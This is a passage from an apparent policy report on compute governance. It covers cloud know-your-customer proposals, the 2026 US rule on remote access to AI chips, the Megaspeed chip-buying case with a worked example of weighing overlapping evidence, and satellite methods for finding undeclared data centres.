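Suppose a provider must report any customer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A company that needs the 10,000 chips in the example splits them equally among four accounts under different names. Each account uses 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the limit, although the company uses three times the limit in total. If the provider linked any two of the accounts, it would have to file a report, because together they use 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

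Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the company would need 32 accounts, which would be harder to run without leaving links between them. But the provider would also have to check many more legitimate customers. A better rule would apply the threshold to the combined usage of all customers under common control and require the provider to look for connections between them.

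Dividing the work between providers is harder to detect, because no provider sees all the accounts. This evasion is more practical for a company that wants to run models than for one that wants to train a very large one. A chatbot can run as many separate copies, but training one model across distant sites is difficult if the connections are slow.

### Know-your-customer proposals

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed an early detailed scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the idea from banks, which must identify customers and report suspicious activity. Under their scheme, governments would set a computing threshold, and cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above it, keep records and report high-risk cases. Governments could then restrict a particular customer's access without cutting off a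 whole country's supply of chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and other colleagues added that cloud companies could verify what customers disclose and help enforce the rules.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained certain powerful models. The companies' foreign resellers would also have had to verify identities. The reporting requirement came from a 2023 executive order, which set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The 90-day job above would have fallen below that threshold even if one account had run all of it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final regulation.

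A January 2026 BIS rule requires companies seeking a licence to export certain AI chips to China to show that the recipient will screen for unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). They must also list remote users in China and several other countries. A supplier can therefore lose a sale because of the recipient's remote users, even if it has never dealt with them.

Privacy is a serious objection to these schemes. Identity records attract thieves, and a customer's computing use can reveal when it plans to release a product. Supporters reply that providers already hold most of this information for billing, and that a high threshold would exempt ordinary users. That answer is convincing for identity and chip-hours, but less so if a regulator can demand everything a provider knows about a customer's traffic.

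The cost of checking ownership depends on the threshold. A tenant with 758 H100s at $2 per chip-hour pays about $13.3 million a year, so even a $5,000 ownership check would add less than 0.04%. Small providers would still need staff who can trace foreign companies, and some checks would fail however much the provider spent, because the company registers are closed.

Providers also fear losing customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. Customers could avoid a rule that covers only American cloud companies more easily than one that covers American chips everywhere. Nvidia argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such limits, but some customers could switch to Chinese chips, and American investigators would then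 learn even less about them.

### The US rule on remote access

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also tightened controls on foundries, is the most extensive know-your-customer requirement so far for rented computing. BIS released it on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so BIS can still change it after public comment.

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre that it knows gives, or will give, restricted companies access to a large amount of computing. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. A London subsidiary with a parent in Shenzhen is therefore restricted.

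The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
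|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example have 158 million TPP, about 13 times the threshold. But TPP measures capacity at one time, not how long a customer uses it. A restricted company could rent 757 H100s for a year without triggering the requirement. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly a third as many as the 90-day job.

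BIS adds up the access that restricted companies receive at one data centre or across "linked" ones, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Opening four accounts at one site therefore doesn't get around the limit, provided that the operator recognises all four as belonging to restricted companies. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital. Fourteen unlinked data centres could each rent 714 H100s to the same Chinese company and stay below the limit.

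The rule also covers indirect access. National Law Review notes that computing supplied through an intermediary counts, so the rule would still apply to the Johor data centre despite the Dubai reseller. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is required when a tenant uses the computing to train or supply models for a restricted company. The London software company's work for the laboratory would therefore require a licence even if the laboratory never logged in.

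#### Duties of suppliers and data centres

To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls those customers. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption removes much of the advantage of not asking, but it is less effective against a reseller who gives a complete but false answer.

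When a supplier ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient that any later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission. BIS treats such a change as a transfer, even if the chips don't move. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get the licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this party need not have taken part in the original sale. Suppliers therefore must keep checking after delivery.

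Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may also affect companies that finance foreign data centres. A lender that depends on a Chinese tenant's rent for repayment now has its own reason to identify the tenant.

The same rule introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Its exemption for American companies applies only if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their ultimate parents, any further end users, the product and the quantity. These reports may be as useful to BIS as the licences, because it can compare them with sales records and site visits. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination, probably because the rule also restores older licence requirements for groups of countries that include it.

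#### Exceptions and dates

The licence requirement has a notable exception for *commercial recommender systems*, which only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. An example is the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. This leaves room for dispute, since the same chips can recommend videos and train a chatbot on the same day.

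The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company might therefore still rent a cluster in Texas without the licence that renting one in Johor would require. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the rule |
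| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way must arrive to keep the old terms |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for existing services to obtain a licence end |

The February deadline applies to data centres that were providing restricted companies with "significant" computing before the rule. If they continue without a licence, they face "future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS will consider each application on its merits, so the rule is not a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies.

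#### Disputes over past rentals and legal authority

In the rule, BIS also interprets an older control, section 744.23. It argues that chips already needed a licence when a restricted company was the only remote user of a data centre's computing or used more than half of it. BIS asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review dates the supposed ban to 2023 and mocks the claim somewhat, while Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable.

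BIS's claim looks like a weak account of what companies could have known, because BIS had treated computing services as outside the regulations in its published opinions, and the 2023 control did not expressly mention remote use. But a supplier that built a data centre mainly for one Chinese tenant now faces a real enforcement risk.

The new licence duty also has legal problems. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed a change in the law to control cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS has a stronger legal basis for controlling the export of a chip for a known use than for requiring a licence for a service that uses chips already abroad.

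#### First reactions

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

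China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect China's interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown* reports that shares in Malaysian companies exposed to data centres fell on 17 November, with MN Holdings and Critical Holdings each down nearly 20% and YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, down almost 10%. Singapore's government began talks with US officials about how the rule would apply. The falls suggest that investors expected Chinese demand or chip deliveries to drop, but they don't show how much of these companies' business came from Chinese tenants.

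### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. The Korea Times reported that in November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disclosed that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to US chips through overseas data centres. In early December, both the Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act were in the Senate's defence bill but not yet law.

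Its effect on rented computing depends on the final wording. A clear power to license remote access would answer the main objection to BIS's authority, but a provision covering only new chip exports would leave the dispute over existing data centres unresolved. Congressional review would also do little to identify tenants unless licence applications had to name them.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter chip controls in the defence bill. The Democrats, who will control both houses from January 2027, have also promised investigations. Congressional committees can demand documents, which may reveal more about past rentals than the act itself.

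### Chinese companies that rented chips abroad

Reporters have documented several rentals from suppliers other than Megaspeed. In June 2024, The Information reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. That August, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Beijing company began using more than 300 servers in Brisbane a few weeks after they were installed. With eight chips each, the servers would have held about 2,400 chips, which is more than three times the new threshold if all were H100s.

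A case in Malaysia involved more concealment. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown there with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Their employer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. As checks on end users became stricter, it began renting through a new Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent. A provider that checked only the tenant's registration would have identified the customer as Malaysian.

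The 2,300 Blackwell chips that The Wall Street Journal traced from Aivres went to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. They filled 32 racks in Jakarta. The racks have about 83 million TPP in total, based on the figures in the hardware table. That is nearly seven times the threshold, so continuing the arrangement after the February deadline would require a licence. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was working through an intermediary to use Blackwell chips near Osaka that belonged to the Japanese company Datasection.

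All these rentals appear to have been lawful at the time under BIS's published opinions, as long as the work did not serve a prohibited purpose such as weapons development. ByteDance's rental is the safest legally, because the chips it used were in the United States and had not been exported. The legal position of the foreign rentals is less certain under BIS's new interpretation. If INF Tech or Tencent used more than half of a data centre's computing, BIS could argue that the supplier had needed a licence for the chips. No court is known to have ruled that way.

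Claims that Chinese models were developed on American chips are much weaker evidence of renting. Singh relays a post on X by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claiming that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwells. Even if this is true, the companies could have used smuggled chips inside China rather than rented ones.

Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity in the days before the rule appeared, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. Auditors can compare each large data centre's tenants before and after the February deadline. If a Chinese tenant leaves and a newly registered company takes over the same cluster within days, the auditor should find out who pays the new bill and whether the old administrators still log in.

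## The Megaspeed case and the weighing of combined evidence

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023 and reportedly rented much of it to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Such rentals seemed lawful at the time, though BIS now argues that some already needed a licence. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed also diverted chips to China, but they have not charged it, and it denies wrongdoing. The evidence includes company registers, trade data, loan filings and an inspection. How much this evidence proves when combined depends on how many separate facts it contains and whether those facts concern control or diversion.

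### From 7Road to the Entity List

A CNN report carried by Scripps News says the company began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. It took the name Megaspeed in March 2023. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* instead dates the Singapore unit itself to 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias in the Entity List entry, which supports the change of name. Singapore's company register sells extracts that include former names, so anyone could have connected Megaspeed with 7Road from March 2023.

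The register was less useful for identifying who ran the company. Alice Huang, who helped establish Megaspeed, was a director only until November 2023, but she was its chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025. An auditor who checked only the directors in 2024 would have missed her. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* calls her the controlling shareholder and names another Singapore company, Swiftdata, as Megaspeed's owner. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now, but this does not establish who owns Swiftdata.

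Trade records revealed the scale of the purchases, which The New York Times put at roughly $2 billion in October 2025. CNN later reported more than $4 billion, and NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* attributes an estimate of $4.6 billion to Bloomberg. At the prices in the Super Micro indictment, $4.6 billion would buy about 260,000 H100-equivalents. CBS News reported that some of the servers came from Aivres, the Californian server maker with Chinese owners. Anyone who paid for shipping data could have seen large deliveries as they arrived, but would have needed a reason to search for an obscure company.

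The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement it issued with the Justice Department in mid-November 2026. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that such a request can bring a buyer under review through its supplier's records before officials contact the buyer.

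In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company on site. The departments involved did not explain Nvidia's decision or publish what the inspectors found. Four months later, Shilov reported that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had any ties to China. No official source had yet publicly confirmed that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

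| Fact | Method that revealed it | When an outsider could know it | What required legal powers or inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former name, 7Road International | Company register | March 2023 | Nothing |
| Large purchases of Nvidia hardware | Trade records | As shipments arrived | Nvidia's complete sales records |
| Speedmatrix's pledge to Apex | Corporate filings | 2024, once the filing was public | The full contract |
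| US inquiry opened in 2024 | Monitoring by Commerce | October 2025 from the press; start date in November 2026 | The suspicious activity that prompted it |
| Nvidia's "no sell" decision | Official statement | November 2026 | Nvidia's reasons |
| On-site check of June 2025 | Inspection | November 2026 | The findings, still unpublished |
| Entity List action | Official notice | 23 November 2026 | The evidence behind it |

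Singapore is investigating whether anyone made false declarations about the servers' purchase and final destinations. Its home affairs ministry found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any related offence, but barred her from returning to the country because she had given inaccurate information "to downplay her role" at Megaspeed. Police in one country have little power to trace servers through others. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Singapore had sought American help to trace server shipments, and two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington.

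The case attracted wide attention only in November 2026, after news of a relationship between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that officials disagreed about the evidence and that the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. The allegation is unproven, so an auditor should not use it as evidence of who controlled the chips.

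### Alibaba's money and Speedmatrix's pledge

Corporate filings by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, show assets of roughly $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. That year, Speedmatrix pledged its whole business as security to Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Apex obtains computing capacity in South-East Asia for Alibaba, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The filings do not disclose how much money the pledge secures.

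The Financial Times described the arrangement as a loan. An unnamed person told CNA that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies around $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, and had received a claim on some of their assets in return. The person said such prepayments were common in the industry. Both descriptions may well refer to the same deal, because a large prepayment works much like a loan that the supplier repays in computing. If a customer pays $300 million for three years' service and the supplier collapses after one, the customer has lost $200 million of service. A claim on the supplier's hardware lets it recover some of that.

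At $2 per chip-hour, $4.2 billion would rent about 80,000 chips for three years. The sum is also 91% of Bloomberg's $4.6 billion figure for Megaspeed's purchases, so Alibaba's money could have paid for most of the fleet. But nobody has published how much of that money went to Megaspeed rather than to the other companies.

Apex therefore had considerable influence without appearing as a shareholder. As a secured creditor, it could claim Speedmatrix's hardware after a default and could probably object to a sale of the chips. These protective rights would not normally give Apex control of Speedmatrix under IFRS 10. Alibaba may have had more influence over how the chips were used. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia hardware on Alibaba's behalf in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL.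 YTL called the allegations speculative and unsubstantiated.

The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. If so, Nvidia knew of a connection that the public could find only by searching Malaysian filings, although Nvidia may not have known about the pledge.

The financing does not show that any chips went to China and, if anything, is slight evidence that they did not. A company that can run its models in Johor has less need to smuggle the same servers to China, and a lender usually wants its collateral to stay where it is. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes Megaspeed, so the list's total would shrink considerably if the chips had stayed in South-East Asia.

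Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted advanced chips subject to US export restrictions. That denial does not rule out that Alibaba used the chips remotely. Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls and that recent reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. It has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and GPU inventory. The review would be more persuasive if the firm gave investigators the serial numbers and let them choose which machines to inspect.

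Malaysian customs officers are checking whether anyone re-exported chips that entered the country for or through Speedmatrix. A matching export declaration, or a server in China with one of Speedmatrix's serial numbers, would be far stronger evidence of diversion than any loan document.

### How much several weak signs prove together

An investigator rarely finds one decisive document and usually has to combine several signs, each of which could have an innocent explanation. Suppose 200 of 10,000 chip buyers, or 2%, have a hidden controller. Suppose also that a recent change of name, unexplained money and purchases far beyond a company's apparent means each occur in half of the buyers with hidden controllers and a tenth of the others. Each sign is then five times as likely in a buyer with a hidden controller as in one without.

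If the signs are independent within each group, all three will appear in 200 × 0.5³ = 25 buyers with hidden controllers and in 9,800 × 0.1³ = 9.8 ordinary ones. The probability that a buyer with all three signs has a hidden controller is

25 / (25 + 9.8) = 72%.

Now suppose that all three signs reflect one underlying fact, so that every buyer has either all of them or none. They will appear in 100 buyers with hidden controllers and 980 ordinary ones, and the probability is only

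100 / (100 + 980) = 9%.

*Odds* give the same results more quickly. A 2% probability means odds of 2 to 98. The investigator multiplies the odds by each independent sign's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the sign is if control is concealed than if it isn't. Three ratios of 5 multiply the odds by 125, which gives 250 to 98, or 72%. If the signs overlap only partly, each later ratio should be smaller. Ratios of 5, 2 and 1.5 would give about 23%.

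| Starting probability | Three independent signs | Three signs of one fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20% | 1% |
| 2% | 72% | 9% |
| 10% | 93% | 36% |

The starting probability matters about as much as the signs. An investigator might reasonably start at 10% for new cloud companies in South-East Asia that buy enormous numbers of chips. But that 10% already takes the size of the purchases into account, so counting it again as a sign would be a mistake.

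Much of the evidence on Megaspeed overlaps. The former name, the Chinese parent and the alias on the Entity List all come from the company's past as part of 7Road. The purchase totals published by three news organisations probably draw on many of the same trade records, so they don't independently confirm each other. The prepayment, the pledge and Alibaba's reported use of the hardware may all be parts of one deal. Nvidia's "no sell" decision came a month after Commerce asked for its sales records and may have been a response to that request. The Entity List action adds little as evidence because the officials behind it had already been investigating Megaspeed.

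That leaves perhaps four groups of evidence, which support different conclusions: Megaspeed's origin in 7Road, the scale of its purchases, Alibaba's money, and whatever Commerce noticed in 2024. Apex's pledge is much more likely if Alibaba has influence that the ownership records do not show. It is probably no more likely if Megaspeed sent chips to China, so its likelihood ratio for diversion is about 1. The public evidence makes it likely that Alibaba had substantial influence over how Megaspeed's hardware was used, but it is weak on diversion. Commerce may have stronger evidence in Nvidia's records or the inspection report.

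Intense scrutiny can also make an ordinary company look suspicious. Suppose that reporters check a company for 30 possible signs of concealment, each of which appears independently in 10% of ordinary companies. An ordinary company will have three signs on average, and about 59% will have at least three, so finding three is no evidence of concealment. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the signs in advance and checking for the same ones at similar companies.

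Reassuring evidence has to count too, because an investigator who records only suspicious results will accuse almost any company that stays under investigation long enough. Suppose that inspectors find every chip they ask for, and that 95% of honest companies would pass this test, compared with only 30% of companies that divert chips. If the probability of diversion was 72% before the inspection, it falls to about 45%.

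Nobody has measured these likelihood ratios for chip buyers. Researchers could start by counting how often each sign occurs among companies convicted of smuggling and among a random sample of other buyers, though convicted smugglers may be unusually careless. Until then, the calculation is most useful for deciding what to look for next. If the starting probability is 2%, an independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise it to 29%, while a fourth article about the same trade records would barely change it.

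### Seventeen months between "no sell" and the blacklist

Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it and 13 months after the main allegations became public. Commerce can list a company for posing a significant risk, without proof that it diverted chips, and it listed Megaspeed on that basis, so doubts about diversion do not explain the delay. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* notes that the rule did not identify the products involved or their intended recipients.

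Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect. That reason was weak after June 2025, because US agents had by then visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive. RedState, citing earlier New York Times reporting, reports that the Justice Department later asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

Politics is a more likely explanation. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) shows that the list stopped growing after October 2025. Press reports in June 2026 attributed the freeze to the administration's wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The freeze also spared more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that Commerce "has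 the pen". A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote, but Commerce chairs it and publishes the rules.

The delay mattered because Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia, and other companies sell servers containing its chips. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and he asked whether Nvidia's ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. Published figures for Aivres' exports to South-East Asia run until February 2026, but they do not show when Megaspeed received its share, so they cannot confirm his claim. In Schneider's *Jensen Returns*, McGuire also considers a best case in which Nvidia knew nothing of Megaspeed's Chinese ties, and concludes that chip companies would then need compliance standards like those for banks.

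#### What the listing covers

In a post reproduced by HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), McGuire also argued that the listing would have "ZERO effect" because BIS had left out the foreign direct product rule, which comes with a Footnote 4 designation and extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods.

The listing requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. As Tom's Hardware points out, Section 734.9(h) makes advanced computing chips subject to those regulations worldwide, with or without Footnote 4. Megaspeed's companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand already needed a licence for these chips under the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule when BIS listed the companies. The listing added a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence.

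Footnote 4 also had a somewhat different purpose in earlier cases. When BIS applied it to 13 companies involved in developing advanced chips in October 2023, foundries needed a licence to send those companies chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Megaspeed buys finished processors and does not order its own designs from a foundry.

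McGuire is right that omitting Footnote 4 leaves a gap. Megaspeed may still be able to buy some foreign-made networking chips, less powerful GPUs and other data-centre equipment that falls outside the regulations. These products could help it maintain or expand its existing clusters. BIS has not said whether the omission was deliberate.

The listing does not require anyone to switch off installed machines or stop renting them out, as Libnanews' *How US restrictions change for customers* points out, but it may make replacement parts harder to get. Malaysia's trade ministry went further and said it would advise data-centre operators not to host or serve the listed companies.

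The seven entries also show how hard it is to list a network by name. BIS places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual Indonesian prefix for a limited company. Malaysia's trade ministry recognises only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian. MSFusion denies any shareholding link with Megaspeed, but this denial does not rule out a contract between them. While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, Megaspeed's listing would not automatically cover a new subsidiary.

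Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List makes future cases easier to prove, because prosecutors can rely on the buyer's name instead of tracing the chips to their final user. CSIS found that six of the first seven US export enforcement actions in 2026 stemmed from Entity List violations. For sales made before the listing, prosecutors still have to show that a particular export was illegal. Peter Harrell, a former White House official, told Schneider that prosecutors have five years to bring a case, and that a later president could revive an investigation unless a pardon or settlement had ended it. A president who took office in January 2029 could therefore pursue violations from 2024 onwards, but it would be too late to prosecute Megaspeed's first purchases in 2023.

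## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

US agents could inspect Megaspeed because they knew where to find it. An auditor has to find an undeclared data centre before counting the chips in it. Large sites are hard to miss because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment takes up space. Below about 10 megawatts, a site looks much like any other commercial building, and there are many more buildings to search.

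An undeclared site may be legal. No complete public list of data centres exists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and companies choose which locations to disclose.

### Cooling, power and construction

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a factory or warehouse. Cooling units with fans on top stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along its sides, and a substation connects it to the grid. A warehouse of the same size has lorries and loading bays around its edges instead.

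These signs are not always visible. In China, substations are often inside a building, where satellites cannot see the transformers. Amazon's standard data centre is a more serious exception, because it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

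Electricity records can reveal a high, steady load. A factory that draws 10 megawatts for ten hours a day and 2 megawatts for the other fourteen averages 5.3 megawatts, or 53% of its peak. A computing site that varies between 9 and 10 megawatts around the clock averages about 95% of its peak. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite official figures for 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A steady 10-megawatt load doesn't identify an AI site, and an auditor needs the utility's cooperation to see that load.

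Infrared cameras are another way to look for heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called them particularly promising because the heat from AI chips is difficult to mask. However, heat shows only that equipment is running, and the source could be a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI data centre.

Construction is often the easiest stage to see. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, and then install cooling equipment and substations. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres. A building of 2,000 square metres, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, fills about 20 pixels. These images might show its construction, but counting its cooling fans takes commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

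Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering a county of 2,000 square kilometres would cost at least $30,000. Analysts usually search free images first and buy detailed ones for a few suspicious places. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images well suited to tracking construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres.

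### Epoch AI's catalogue

Epoch AI's searches usually start with a news report, a company announcement or a rumour. After reading that Amazon had built data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find one site while looking for another. For example, a search for a Meta data centre in Ohio also turned up Amazon and Microsoft buildings.

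Permits add details that images cannot show. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and power and may name the site's owner. Backup generators can often run the whole site, so their total power gives a rough estimate of the site's capacity. The estimate is less reliable for the largest AI data centres, which increasingly have less backup power than they need at peak demand.

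To estimate the power of the computing equipment from an image, Epoch AI uses

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one building on Google's Omaha site, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model put the total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. At the standard 3 gallons a minute per cooling ton and 4,396 watts per ton, that comes to

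144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 megawatts.

The model is usually less accurate than this close match suggests. About 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a site has an estimated 100 megawatts of IT power, and each 1,000-watt chip needs 1,740 watts once the rest of the equipment is included, the site can run about 57,000 chips. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the true number between 41,000 and 80,000. Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an absurdly high estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

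Researchers can reduce such errors by comparing several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI had six sources on the total power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Company statements also need checking. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Satellite images from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The steel did not seem close to complete until August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

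Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how researchers can follow a site in a country that publishes fewer documents. Land clearing at the site, in Inner Mongolia, began in October 2023. A satellite image from June 2025 showed coloured smears on the first building's cooling fans. Some satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so only turning fans leave smears. Epoch AI concluded that the building was running. By August 2026 two more buildings were in use, and Epoch AI estimated the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

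The catalogue covered just over a dozen sites when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced it in November 2025. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest figures are 99 sites and, on 3 December, an estimated 46% of capacity, so Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15%, published in July, is out of date. The 90% range for the 46% estimate is 30% to 79%, so the catalogue could be missing between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing capacity.

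Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's data is probably not hidden, because Epoch AI generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024, gives priority to large ones, and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States. The five largest sites hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, so a fairly short list can cover a large share of the world's computing. But the same methods might not find a small site whose owner had never mentioned it.

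### Detection at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the signs fade as a site gets smaller. Their starting assumption is that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Similar-looking or similarly powered sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Large factories and cryptocurrency mines |
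| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Factories, hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Millions of ordinary businesses |

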